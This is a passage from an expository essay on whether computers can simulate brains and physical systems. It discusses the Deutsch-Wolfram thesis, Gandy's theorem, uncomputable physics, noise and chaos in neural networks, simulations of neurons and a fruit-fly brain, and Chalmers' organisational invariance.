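Chalmers denies that anyone can explain consciousness in purely physical terms, but he thinks that basic laws connect physical processes with experience, and that the right computation would bring experience about. He proposes to treat experience as basic, as physicists did with electric charge when they failed to explain it mechanically. Such laws would explain which systems are conscious, and perhaps what their experiences are like, but not why the laws themselves hold. Whether this counts as a scientific explanation of consciousness depends on whether such an explanation must reduce consciousness to physics.

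Wide mechanism allows consciousness to be explained even if a computer can't simulate it. If the brain were a machine that no Turing machine can simulate, neuroscientists might still show how its parts together produce experience, which would solve even the hard problem.

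## Whether physics allows processes that no computer can simulate

A brain could be a machine that no Turing machine can simulate only if the laws of physics allow such machines. According to the *Deutsch-Wolfram thesis*, they don't, since a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. If this thesis is true, the second step of Johnson-Laird's argument holds for brains, hurricanes and every other finite system.

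### What the thesis claims

Two physicists proposed versions of the thesis in 1985. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, expected universal computers to be able to simulate any physical system, provided that information has a finite density in space and travels at a finite rate. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a universal computer "operating by finite means" could simulate every finite physical system perfectly. By finite means he meant that each step takes at least some minimum time, involves only a finite part of the machine, and follows a rule that can be written down in full.

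Deutsch saw that a Turing machine doesn't meet this standard in classical physics. A pendulum's angle can be any real number within its range, so most of its positions correspond to no finite input. Copeland points out that a Turing machine can't even add two real numbers if their sum is uncomputable, because it can't write out the sum digit by digit. Deutsch therefore replaced the Turing machine with a universal quantum computer, whose states also vary continuously. This computer still can't compute the halting function H, because the only functions of whole numbers it can compute are those a Turing machine can.

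The other solution is to keep the Turing machine and accept approximate answers, which is why the thesis refers to "any chosen accuracy". Given enough digits of two numbers, a Turing machine can compute their sum to any number of decimal places. It can also approximate many processes that change over time to any chosen accuracy. For example, if small errors in a system double every second, a starting error grows about a million times in 20 seconds. To calculate the system's state after 20 seconds to within a thousandth, the program therefore needs the starting state to within about a billionth.

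The same program has to work for every level of accuracy. If each level could have its own program, the thesis would be trivial, because every finite list of rounded-off states has some program that prints it, whatever laws the system follows.

Deutsch considers his principle empirical, like the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute it, since nobody can check every program that might simulate a puzzling system. But physicists might accept a well-tested theory that conflicts with it. For instance, a theory might imply that a device could determine within a fixed time whether any given program halts. This theory would be refuted if a program halted on an ordinary computer after the device had indicated that it never would. If the theory survived such tests and made other successful predictions, physicists would have a reason to give up the principle.

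No accepted theory is like this, which is some evidence for the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, but nobody has derived the thesis from the laws of physics. *Quantized* gives one reason: physicists don't yet know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, so they can't be sure that a computer could simulate an evaporating black hole. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more optimistic and points to research that describes quantum gravity using circuits that act on finite sets of quantum bits.

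*Hypercomputation* (2002) distinguishes whether nature contains processes that no Turing machine can simulate from whether anyone could use them to build a more powerful computer. A process that nobody could use this way would still refute the thesis that a computer can simulate every physical process, and it would bear on consciousness if brains depended on it.

### Gandy's theorem

The logician Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's student, gave the best general argument for a thesis of this kind in 1980. Turing had analysed a clerk who changes one symbol at a time. Gandy wanted to cover machines in which many parts change at once. In words, he assumed that:

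- the machine works in separate steps, and each state determines the next;
- it consists of basic parts of a limited number of kinds;
- the parts can't be smaller than a certain size;
- no effect travels faster than a certain speed, so what happens to a part during one step depends only on its surroundings.

Gandy turned these assumptions into four axioms and proved that a Turing machine can calculate what any machine that satisfies the axioms will do. The main idea is that the region that can affect a given part during one step holds only a limited number of parts, of a limited number of kinds. Each part therefore has only finitely many possible surroundings, and a finite table can list what happens in each.

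The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a small example. It is a grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays live, a live cell with two live neighbours stays live, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A cell's next state depends on nine cells, itself and its eight neighbours, so the complete table of rules has 2⁹ = 512 rows. All the cells change at once, but a Turing machine can copy the grid and update it one cell at a time, reaching the same pattern more slowly.

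Nobody disputes the theorem, but critics doubt that all physical systems satisfy its assumptions. Gandy himself excluded analogue machines, whose quantities vary continuously. He also noted that a machine in Newton's physics could break his limits, because Newton's laws allow rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some asynchronous systems, whose parts don't change in shared steps, don't satisfy the assumptions either.

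Gandy's argument also relies on the laws staying the same. If the table for the Game of Life changed from step to step according to an uncomputable function, each cell's change would still depend only on its surroundings, but no Turing machine could compute the whole sequence of patterns. There is no evidence that real laws change in this way. Gandy's theorem is therefore a strong reason to accept the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis for machines with separate states and fixed local laws, but it does not cover the many natural systems that seem to be continuous.

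### Machines that finish an infinite task

An *accelerating Turing machine* has the same parts and instructions as an ordinary one, but each operation takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes one moment, the time the machine needs for n operations is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

The first four operations take 1.875 moments in total, and the first ten take about 1.998. Any finite number of operations takes less than two moments, so the machine completes infinitely many within two moments.

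Such a machine could find any value of H. To find H(12, 5), it writes 0 on a square reserved for the answer, then simulates machine number 12 on input 5. If the simulated machine halts, the accelerating machine goes back and changes the 0 to 1. Otherwise, it never returns to that square. Two moments after the start, the square shows the right answer. A Turing machine can reproduce each of these operations, but it can't compute what the square shows after all of them.

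This proves that a machine can be logically possible even though no Turing machine can do what it does, but it is much harder to see how such a machine could exist. If the first operation took a second and each operation moved the tape by a centimetre, the tape would have to move faster than light at the 36th operation. Halving the width of the squares each time would avoid this, but the squares would be smaller than atoms before the 30th operation. The machine also violates Deutsch's requirement that each step take at least some minimum time.

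A *relativistic computer* would complete an infinite search without speeding up. It relies on a well-confirmed prediction of general relativity, that clocks run at different rates in different gravitational fields. Itamar Pitowsky described the idea in a 1987 lecture, and István Németi and colleagues later worked out a version that uses a huge rotating black hole. A traveller leaves an ordinary computer outside the black hole, set to keep running a program and send a signal if it halts. She then falls in. According to the equations for such an ideal black hole, the computer's entire future fits into a finite part of her journey. If she has received no signal by the end of that part, she knows the program never halts.

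Gandy's theorem doesn't apply here, even though every step the computer takes is ordinary. Gandy assumed that each state follows from the one just before it, but what the traveller learns at the end depends on infinitely many earlier steps, none of which is the last.

Németi and his colleagues say that their computer is "not in conflict with presently accepted scientific principles" and that people might even build one. They have shown that the equations of general relativity have suitable solutions, but real black holes may not match them. The computer would need unlimited tape and energy, and would have to last for ever. Signals it sent late would reach the traveller with enormous energy, and many physicists expect even small disturbances to destroy the region she must pass through. A brain has neither unlimited storage nor an unlimited lifetime, and it is doubtful that a system with both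 counts as finite, as the thesis requires.

### A wave with an uncomputable height

Continuous systems can behave in uncomputable ways without an infinite tape. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start in a shape that a Turing machine can compute and soon take a shape that no Turing machine can compute.

Consider a wave that is the same in all directions around a central point. At the start nothing is moving, and f(r) is the height of the wave at distance r from the centre. If waves travel one unit of distance in one unit of time, the height at the centre after a time t is

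f(t) + t × f′(t)

where f′(t) is the slope of the original wave at distance t. After one unit of time, the height at the centre therefore depends on how steep the wave originally was at distance 1, as well as on how high it was there.

A Turing machine may be able to compute the height of a curve everywhere but not its slope. One can construct such a curve by letting a Turing machine run all programs side by side and list the ones that halt, in the order in which it finds them. Call their numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Now build f out of ripples, where ripple number n is

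2^(−aₙ) × 2^(−n) × sin(2ⁿ(r − 1))

(The ripples fade out away from r = 1.) Ripple n is less than 2^(−n) high, so about ten ripples are enough to compute f to within a thousandth. But at r = 1 the slope of ripple n is 2^(−aₙ), which can be large however late the ripple comes. The slope of the whole wave there is

2^(−a₁) + 2^(−a₂) + 2^(−a₃) + …

The kth binary digit of this total is 1 if program k halts and 0 if it doesn't, so no Turing machine can compute the total. Since every ripple has height zero at r = 1, the height at the centre after one unit of time is this uncomputable number. A Turing machine can keep adding terms, but it can never compute how close its sum is to the total, because a program with a low number might still halt and add a large term.

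Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 that this probably won't help anyone build a computer that can compute things that Turing machines can't. They proved that a Turing machine can compute how such waves develop if it receives the slopes of the starting wave as well as its heights. In the example above, the uncomputable number was already present at the start as a slope, which the wave then turned into a height.

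This reply depends on treating slopes as part of a wave's physical state, and there is good reason to do so, because the energy stored in a wave in an elastic medium depends on how steep the wave is. A late ripple is extremely low but may hold a lot of energy, so leaving it out would produce a significantly different wave. Real materials are also made of atoms. If the unit of distance is a metre, the 35th ripple has a wavelength about the size of an atom, and no material could carry the ripples after it. Pour-El and Richards's theorem shows that a familiar law doesn't guarantee computable behaviour. Copeland writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it is still an open question whether nature could ever supply the starting wave.

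### Randomness

Many physicists think some quantum events are truly random. Suppose someone measures one particle after another, and each measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If she continued forever, the chance that any Turing machine could generate her sequence would be zero, because almost all infinite sequences are uncomputable. So if a simulation has to reproduce what actually happens, true randomness refutes the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis.

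Deutsch instead counts two machines as equivalent if every possible result of every experiment on them has the same probability for both. A Turing machine can often calculate these probabilities. To produce a typical history, it would also need random numbers, which an ordinary Turing machine lacks because its rules determine every step.

One might suspect that adding a source of random numbers makes the machine more powerful and so concedes the point. But in 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that a Turing machine that can toss a fair coin computes no functions that an ordinary one can't. Suppose that the coin-tossing machine usually gives the right answer. An ordinary machine can follow every possible series of tosses and add up the probabilities until one answer has more than half of the total. (A biased coin can be different. If the probability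 of heads were an uncomputable number, a machine could estimate its digits by tossing the coin often enough, so the coin would work as an oracle.)

Deutsch's test seems right for Johnson-Laird's comparison with the weather. If someone could return a storm to the same state and let it develop again, random events would make the second storm differ from the first. A simulation with the right probabilities would match the first storm as well as the second storm did, which is all anyone could reasonably ask of it. True randomness therefore limits what anyone can predict, but it doesn't give a brain an ability that a computer with a source of random numbers lacks.

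### The spectral gap

Quantum physics also has uncomputable problems that don't depend on chance. A quantum system has a lowest possible energy, and the *spectral gap* is the difference between that energy and the next level up. Physicists call a material gapped if this difference stays above some fixed positive amount however large the piece, and gapless if the levels above the lowest one form a continuous range. This distinction largely determines how the material behaves at low temperatures.

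*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no Turing machine can determine whether any given material is gapped from a description of how its neighbouring particles interact. The proof uses imaginary materials whose lowest-energy state contains a record of a Turing machine's computation. Whether such a material is gapped depends on whether the computation halts, so a general method for finding gaps would solve the halting problem. The result also implies that the axioms of mathematics don't settle whether some of these materials are gapped.

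The physicist Seth Lloyd claimed to have already proved this in papers from 1993 and 1994. In reply, Cubitt, Pérez-García and Wolf (2016), in *Comment on "On the uncomputability of the spectral gap"*, distinguished the problem for quantum systems in general from the problem for many-particle systems. Their own theorem is about many-particle systems, which are closer to the materials physicists study.

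*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends the result to chains of particles, and *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extends it to interactions with rotational symmetry. But Cubitt and his colleagues said in 2015 that they didn't know whether the result would hold for more natural models. Small changes to a model also matter, because no real material matches a model exactly. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) examines how fragile the effect is in chains.

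The theorem is about materials of unlimited size. Any finite piece has a finite list of energy levels, and a Turing machine can compute them to any accuracy. For 20 particles with two states each, the calculation involves a table with about a million rows and a million columns. For a visible crystal, the table would be impossibly large in practice, though not in principle. But a Turing machine can't compute how large a piece has to be before we can tell from its levels whether the material is gapped. If it could, it could also calculate the levels of a piece of that size and so solve the halting problem.

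### Unanswerable questions about ordinary processes

Copeland and the philosopher Oron Shagrir define the *Total thesis* as the claim that a Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of any system's behaviour. This is stronger than the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis. If a universal Turing machine counts as a physical system, it is a counterexample to the Total thesis, because another Turing machine can simulate it but can't always predict whether it will halt. If real materials behaved like those Cubitt and his colleagues describe, they would refute the Total thesis in the same way, but a computer could still simulate them.

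In the Game of Life, some patterns die out, some settle down and others grow for ever. No program can determine the eventual fate of every pattern, because some patterns work as universal Turing machines. But a computer can still find out what any pattern will look like after a million steps by applying the game's rules a million times. Wolfram made the same point in 1985 about systems of this kind.

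Refuting the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis would require a system whose state after some definite time depends on an uncomputable function. Pour-El and Richards's wave is such a system, so it is more relevant to simulation than the spectral gap, even though its starting state may be impossible. Most uncomputable questions in physics are about what eventually happens or about infinitely large systems. Whether a person will ever think of her childhood home again could in principle be uncomputable too, even if a computer could simulate her brain for any number of years.

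### Is the universe impossible to simulate?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim that undecidability does rule out simulation, and that the universe therefore can't be a simulation. According to Castanet's *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation*, the team had "mathematically proven" this. Their argument runs as follows:

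1. If a theory of quantum gravity were purely computational, it would be a consistent formal system with finitely many axioms, strong enough for arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's theorem, such a system leaves some truths unproved. Theorems by the logician Alfred Tarski and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin set further limits: the system can't define truth for its own language, and it can't prove certain facts about complexity.
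3. Some of the unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. A complete theory therefore needs something non-algorithmic. The team adds a "truth predicate" from outside the system, which picks out truths without proving them.
5. Every simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave out the facts that depend on the truth predicate.

They cite the undecidability of the spectral gap problem and similar results as evidence for the fourth step. They also appeal to Lucas and Penrose's view that human understanding goes beyond computation.

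The main objection is that a simulation doesn't have to prove anything. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, uses the Game of Life as an example: there are truths about the game that a given formal system can't prove, but a computer runs the game without difficulty, because finding the next pattern never requires it to settle those truths. A commenter in the forum discussion *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) makes the same objection, that the argument would apply equally to the Game of Life. This is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem. (Redden also writes that nobody has shown any machine more powerful than a Turing machine to be physically possible "due to the Church-Turing thesis". That is the mistake Copeland warns against, but the objection doesn't depend on it.)

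The third step also has problems. Gödel's theorem shows that some truths about numbers are unprovable, but Faizal and colleagues don't derive any fact about a black hole from it. They also misstate Chaitin's theorem as the claim that every sentence above a certain complexity is undecidable. For example, a sentence stating that a particular random string of a billion digits is identical to itself is at least roughly as complex as the string, but its proof takes one line. Chaitin's theorem is about sentences stating that a particular string has no short program. Even when a formal system can't prove such a sentence, a program can still print the string, along with every other string of the same length. So if a black hole has finitely many possible microscopic states, Chaitin's theorem doesn't prevent a computer from representing the actual one.

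The spectral gap doesn't support Faizal and colleagues' argument either, since it is uncomputable only for materials of unlimited size. They write that their truth predicate would be "actualized in nature", and suggest that it might operate when gravity makes a quantum superposition collapse. This is Penrose's hypothesis that collapse follows an uncomputable rule. It needs evidence from physics, which the theorems of Gödel, Tarski and Chaitin don't provide.

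In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), the physicist David Wolpert instead assumes a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, that a computer could reproduce every physical process. He proves that people could then be living in a simulation that they themselves are running. He also uses Henry Rice's theorem that, for any non-trivial question about what a program computes, no single program can give the right answer for every program. From this he shows that some questions about simulated universes would have no computable answer. The Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) reports that a later version of this work appeared in a physics journal in December 2025, and that the work offers no experimental tests. Because Wolpert's proofs assume that a computer could reproduce every physical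 process, they can't be evidence that one could.

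## Whether anything in the brain resists simulation

The Deutsch-Wolfram thesis says that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system. Even if this is false of black holes, it might still be true of brains. Brains are small, warm and noisy, and each one works for a limited time, which makes it easier to argue that a Turing machine could simulate a brain in principle, given unlimited time and tape. Whether a real computer could do it in practice is a separate question.

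### A table of every possible life

No Turing machine computes the halting function H, which has infinitely many possible inputs. But a brain may have only finitely many, and any function with finitely many inputs is Turing-computable, because a program can list the output for each input.

Suppose that a million nerve fibres carry signals into a brain, and that in each millisecond a fibre either fires or doesn't. Eighty years contain about 2.5 × 10¹² milliseconds, so a lifetime's input amounts to about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ yes-or-no facts. The number of possible input histories is therefore about

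2^(2.5 × 10¹⁸)

This number would have about 750 quadrillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. But it is finite, so a table could list every possible history up to each moment of the person's life, together with the signals the brain would send to the muscles next. A machine that looked up each response in the table would behave as that brain would in any life the person might have led.

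More fibres or finer timing would make the table longer but not infinite. Some inputs, such as temperature and hormone levels, vary continuously, so the table would have to round them. Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that sufficiently fine rounding would not change what a person does, because no physical system can amplify differences without limit. If the brain sometimes responds at random, the table can give the probability of each response, and the machine can use random numbers to choose among them.

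A list of what a machine does next in every state is possible only if the machine has finitely many states, but the table of lives works even if the brain has infinitely many. Like the list, the table also works if the brain contains an oracle for H.

This generality is also the argument's weakness. The argument proves that a table exists but gives no way to fill it in. Adding the brain's state at each moment, to ten decimal places, would turn the table into a simulation, but such a table exists for any system that lasts a limited time. So the second step of Johnson-Laird's argument is true of brains in a sense so weak that it would be true even if Penrose were right about physics. People who say a computer could simulate the brain usually mean that a single program of manageable length could calculate each state from the one before, to any desired accuracy.

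### Block's conversation machine

Block uses a smaller table to argue that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. He imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers first collect every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks all make sense. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its second line. After the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

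This machine would pass for a person, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant at chess.

Nobody could build the machine as described. Block considers an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Anyone who uses the table of lives to defend Johnson-Laird has to ignore the table's size in the same way.

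*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One might argue, for instance, that it would run out of things to say after an hour. Block answers that the programmers could prepare for any fixed length of time, and that people can't talk for ever either.

Block's argument is about thought, but it seems at least as strong for experience. Suppose the machine types "that hurts". When a person says this after touching a hot stove, the state that makes her say it also distracts her, puts her in a bad mood and makes her wary of the stove. The machine finds its answer by a search, and nothing in it has these other effects. A functionalist can therefore agree with Searle that the machine feels nothing. So the table supports Johnson-Laird's second step only with a kind of program that is useless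 for his third.

A program that calculates a brain's states one after another is more promising than the table. Block mentions programs that would compute the movements of a person's particles or the states of her neurons, though he doubts that they would think, either. If such a program can run for an hour, it may be able to run for a decade on the same equipment, because it solves the same equations over and over. An extra millisecond of life adds a little more calculation, but it multiplies the number of histories in the table by 2^1,000,000.

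### Exact weights

A step-by-step program has to round off the brain's internal quantities as well as its inputs. Rounding would fail if the brain's behaviour depended on infinitely many digits of some quantity. Mathematicians have studied how much such digits could matter using recurrent networks of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, and keeps the result within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1.

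According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), what such a network can compute depends on the kind of numbers its weights are:

| Weights | What the network can do |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers | What a finite automaton can do, which is a machine with a limited number of states and no tape |
| Fractions | Whatever a Turing machine can do |
| Any real numbers | Some things that no Turing machine can do |

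Fractions help because a neuron can use them as an unlimited memory. Suppose a network has to check whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It can set one neuron to 1, halve its value for each a, double it for each b, and see whether the value is exactly 1 at the end. A finite automaton can't do this for strings of every length, because it runs out of states to count with.

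The last row of the table is Siegelmann and Sontag's result. In a simplified version, one weight is a number whose binary digits are the values of H in some fixed order, such as 0.0110…, and the network doubles it repeatedly. The first doubling gives 0.110…, so the first digit is 0. The second gives 1.10…, so the next digit is 1. The network subtracts the 1 and keeps doubling. It reads off answers that no Turing machine can compute, just as Copeland's imaginary oracle reads them from a stored charge.

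### What noise does

Both methods fail if the network is slightly inexact. Suppose random disturbances change a neuron's value by about 10⁻¹⁰. Since 2³³ is nearly 10¹⁰, a value halved 33 times is about as small as the disturbances, so the network loses the count. Reading the weight fails after about the same number of digits, because each doubling also doubles the error.

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, prove that a noisy analog system can recognise only the patterns that a finite automaton can. In their model, noise shifts the system's state at every step. The system has to answer yes-or-no questions about its input, and the probability of a right answer has to stay above one half by some fixed margin. The result holds however weak the noise is and however long the system runs, even if the system's weights are exact real numbers,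 as long as the noise meets a mild smoothness condition.

The proof uses the fact that a noisy system's past input determines only the probabilities of its possible present states. If two inputs lead to nearly the same probabilities, the system's later behavior can't reliably depend on which one it received. Noise makes the probabilities so similar that only a limited number of cases differ enough to matter, and a finite automaton can represent each case with one state.

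The theorem also covers networks whose neurons fire in separate pulses, as real neurons do. Maass and Orponen divide time into windows of, say, 30 milliseconds, in which a neuron might fire up to 15 times, and treat the exact time of each pulse as a real number. Networks can do even less when the noise is Gaussian, or bell-shaped. Maass and Sontag show in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize* that such networks can't recognise many of the patterns that a finite automaton can. Gaussian noise occasionally produces a very large jump, so a network can't store indefinitely whether the first symbol it received was an "a".

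*On the possible Computational Power of the Human Mind* proposes using these networks to classify what the mind might compute, but points out that noise limits the precision of real analogue devices. Brains are noisy too, because the channels that let charged particles into a neuron open and close partly at random. Maass and Orponen's theorem is therefore a strong reason to think that continuous quantities don't give brains abilities that Turing machines lack. It supports Chalmers's claim that random disturbances drown out very small variations in the brain.

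The theorem covers only reliable yes-or-no answers, not every state that a brain goes through. It also proves that a suitable automaton exists without guaranteeing that anyone could work out which one it is, a limitation it shares with the table of lives.

Uncomputable information could also enter a network without any exact quantities. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks whose weights change over time are as powerful as networks with exact real weights, even if each changing weight takes only two values. A connection between neurons that switched on and off according to the values of H would be enough, but something would have to make it follow H. Connections in the brain change with the recent activity of the neurons they join, among other things, and nobody has found a cause that supplies uncomputable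 values. Davis's complaint about real-valued weights therefore applies here too.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly. A simple example is the logistic map, a rule for turning one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

x → 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. Each step roughly doubles a small error, on average. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore grows to about 0.86 (2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰) after 33 steps, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Someone who measured the starting value to ten decimal places could predict about thirty steps and would be guessing after that.

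A change of variable explains why. If x = sin²(πθ), then 4x(1 − x) = sin²(2πθ), so each step doubles θ. This moves the binary digits of θ one place to the left, as the network did with the digits of its weight. A measurement gives only the first few dozen digits, so the later values of x depend on digits that nobody has measured.

A Turing machine can still compute the sequence. No step multiplies an error by more than 4, so a program needs at most two extra binary digits for each step. An ordinary laptop can find the thousandth value after 0.3 to three decimal places in an instant, working with about 2,010 binary digits. Chaos makes it hard to predict a system from measurements, but it doesn't make the system's behaviour uncomputable.

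If brains are chaotic, as the weather is, a simulation of a particular brain would soon diverge from it, because nobody could measure the starting state precisely enough. It could still be a good simulation of a brain of that kind. Two runs of the logistic map whose starting values differ by 10⁻¹⁰ will disagree about almost every value after the fortieth. Yet in the long run, both will normally spend about 20 per cent of their steps below 0.1 and half of them below 0.5, so each is a typical history of the same system. Similarly, at breakfast a simulated woman might remember her grandmother's kitchen while the real woman thinks about her train, but the real woman could easily have had the simulated thought.

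Such a simulation can't reliably predict what this woman will decide next year. But Johnson-Laird's argument requires only that a program can model consciousness as programs model the weather, and simulated storms also diverge from real ones. If brains of a certain kind are conscious, a typical history of such a brain is a history of a conscious brain, even if nobody ever lives through it.

Chaos could cause more trouble if the starting state were uncomputable. If the digits of θ were the values of H, the logistic map would turn them one by one into large movements of x, and no Turing machine could compute the sequence. But a real brain doesn't hold a quantity steady to hundreds of digits. Differences that small come from the random jostling of molecules, so chaos would amplify randomness rather than a stored list of answers. A program with a source of random numbers can imitate that randomness.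 Penrose's proposal for microtubules avoids this reply only because he supposes the events there are neither random nor computable.

### How much calculation a brain would need

None of this guarantees that a real computer could run the simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a separate claim about efficiency, the *extended Church-Turing thesis*, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao stated in 2003. According to the thesis, if a device computes a function in time T, a Turing machine can compute it in time Tᵏ, where k is a fixed number that depends on the problem. For example, if k is 2 and the device takes a thousand steps, the Turing machine needs no more than about a million.

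Ordinary computers may be unable to simulate quantum computers efficiently, though researchers still debate this. A full description of 300 interacting particles with two states each can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thinking depended on quantum computation on this scale, a Turing machine could simulate a brain in principle, but no ordinary computer could in practice. Physicists have calculated that superpositions in warm tissue last a very short time, so thinking is unlikely to depend on such computation.

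If the brain doesn't work like a quantum computer, the computing resources needed to simulate it depend mainly on how much detail matters. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections between them. Storing one four-byte number for each connection would take about 400 terabytes, which a large computer centre can hold. Storing one for each of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ atoms would take far more storage than exists in the world. A model that had to include the metabolism of every cell would fall in between. Neuroscientists can find out how much detail they can leave out only by building models and testing them.

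### Simulating a neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complicated a single neuron is by finding how large an artificial network has to be to imitate it. They started with the integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard simplified model that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden unit could predict this model's firing times to the millisecond.

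They then turned to a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. It reproduces the shape of the cell's branches and the electrical behaviour of its membrane, and running it requires solving thousands of equations. The researchers fed random signals to the model and trained networks to predict its output from the same signals. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. Given one random millisecond in which the model cell fires and another in which it doesn't, this network scores the first higher about 99 times in 100. It also accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the model cell's voltage, and runs several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model.

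The version that the team published in 2021, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, puts the required depth at five to eight layers. The researchers attribute most of the complexity to the NMDA receptor, whose effect depends on what is happening at neighbouring points on the same branch. Human neurons seem more complicated still. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of every depth tested predicted a model of a human cell less accurately than a model of a rat cell, partly because the human cell has larger and more complex branches.

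These results help estimate how much computing power a brain simulation would need. A single neuron may need a network of hundreds of units rather than one, but there is a faster substitute for the detailed equations. The results can't show that real neurons are computable, because the cell the networks were trained to imitate was itself a computer program. A Turing machine could already compute everything it did, and the experiment would have come out the same even if real neurons contained an oracle. To test whether a program can reproduce a real neuron's behavior, researchers have to compare its predictions with recordings from living cells.

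### Simulating a fly

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tested their simulation against living animals. They modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain, using a map of about 50 million connections that other researchers had made from electron microscope images. An earlier model, described in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, had 20,089 neurons and about a million connections.

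The new model uses simple integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and signals from other neurons push it up or down in proportion to the number of connections. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and the voltage returns to its resting level. Otherwise, it drifts back. The researchers took all of the model's settings from earlier work except how strongly a single connection affects the next neuron.

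When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread through the model and, in every run, reached a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, the activity reached that neuron in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on how a fly's brain is wired.

They then activated 106 types of neuron, first in the model and then in real flies whose neurons they had altered to respond to light. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did. The model also predicted that a certain group of taste neurons would inhibit feeding, and in real flies they did, although researchers had thought that these neurons attracted flies to food.

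Altogether, the team tested 164 predictions, and 91 per cent agreed with what the flies did. This figure overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the 106 types have no effect on the proboscis, and the model could score well on them by always predicting no effect. Without the experiment on those types, the figure is 84 per cent.

The model predicts which neurons respond and whether the fly feeds or cleans its antennae. It doesn't reproduce any individual fly's brain activity from moment to moment, and the researchers don't expect its firing rates to be accurate. It treats all neurons as alike apart from their connections. It leaves out their shapes, the direct electrical links between some of them, and chemical signals that spread over long distances. It also doesn't represent hunger or any other internal state.

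These simplifications probably explain some of the model's mistakes. In real flies, a neuron type called Phantom triggers feeding, but the model predicted that it wouldn't. Phantom seems to work by silencing another neuron that normally holds feeding back. In the model, every neuron is silent until something activates it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another type, Usnea, probably works by releasing signalling chemicals that the model doesn't include. Programmers could add both features with ordinary equations. An uncomputable process would be a plausible explanation only if such errors persisted after researchers added the missing biology, and those errors followed a pattern that chance couldn't explain.

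## Whether running the right program is enough for consciousness

Suppose that neuroscientists write a program that computes every state of a woman's brain to any desired accuracy. This would show that a computer can simulate her. But people could still dispute Johnson-Laird's third step, which concerns whether running the program would produce her experiences or only describe them if functionalism is true. Chalmers gives the best-known argument that filling the right causal roles is enough for experience. Whether a program can fill those roles depends on what it takes for a physical object to run a program, which philosophers have found hard to say.

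### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends *organisational invariance*, the principle that if a system has conscious experiences, any other system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same ones. A system's functional organisation is the pattern in which its parts affect one another, respond to inputs and cause outputs. A fine-grained description of a brain might treat each neuron as one part.

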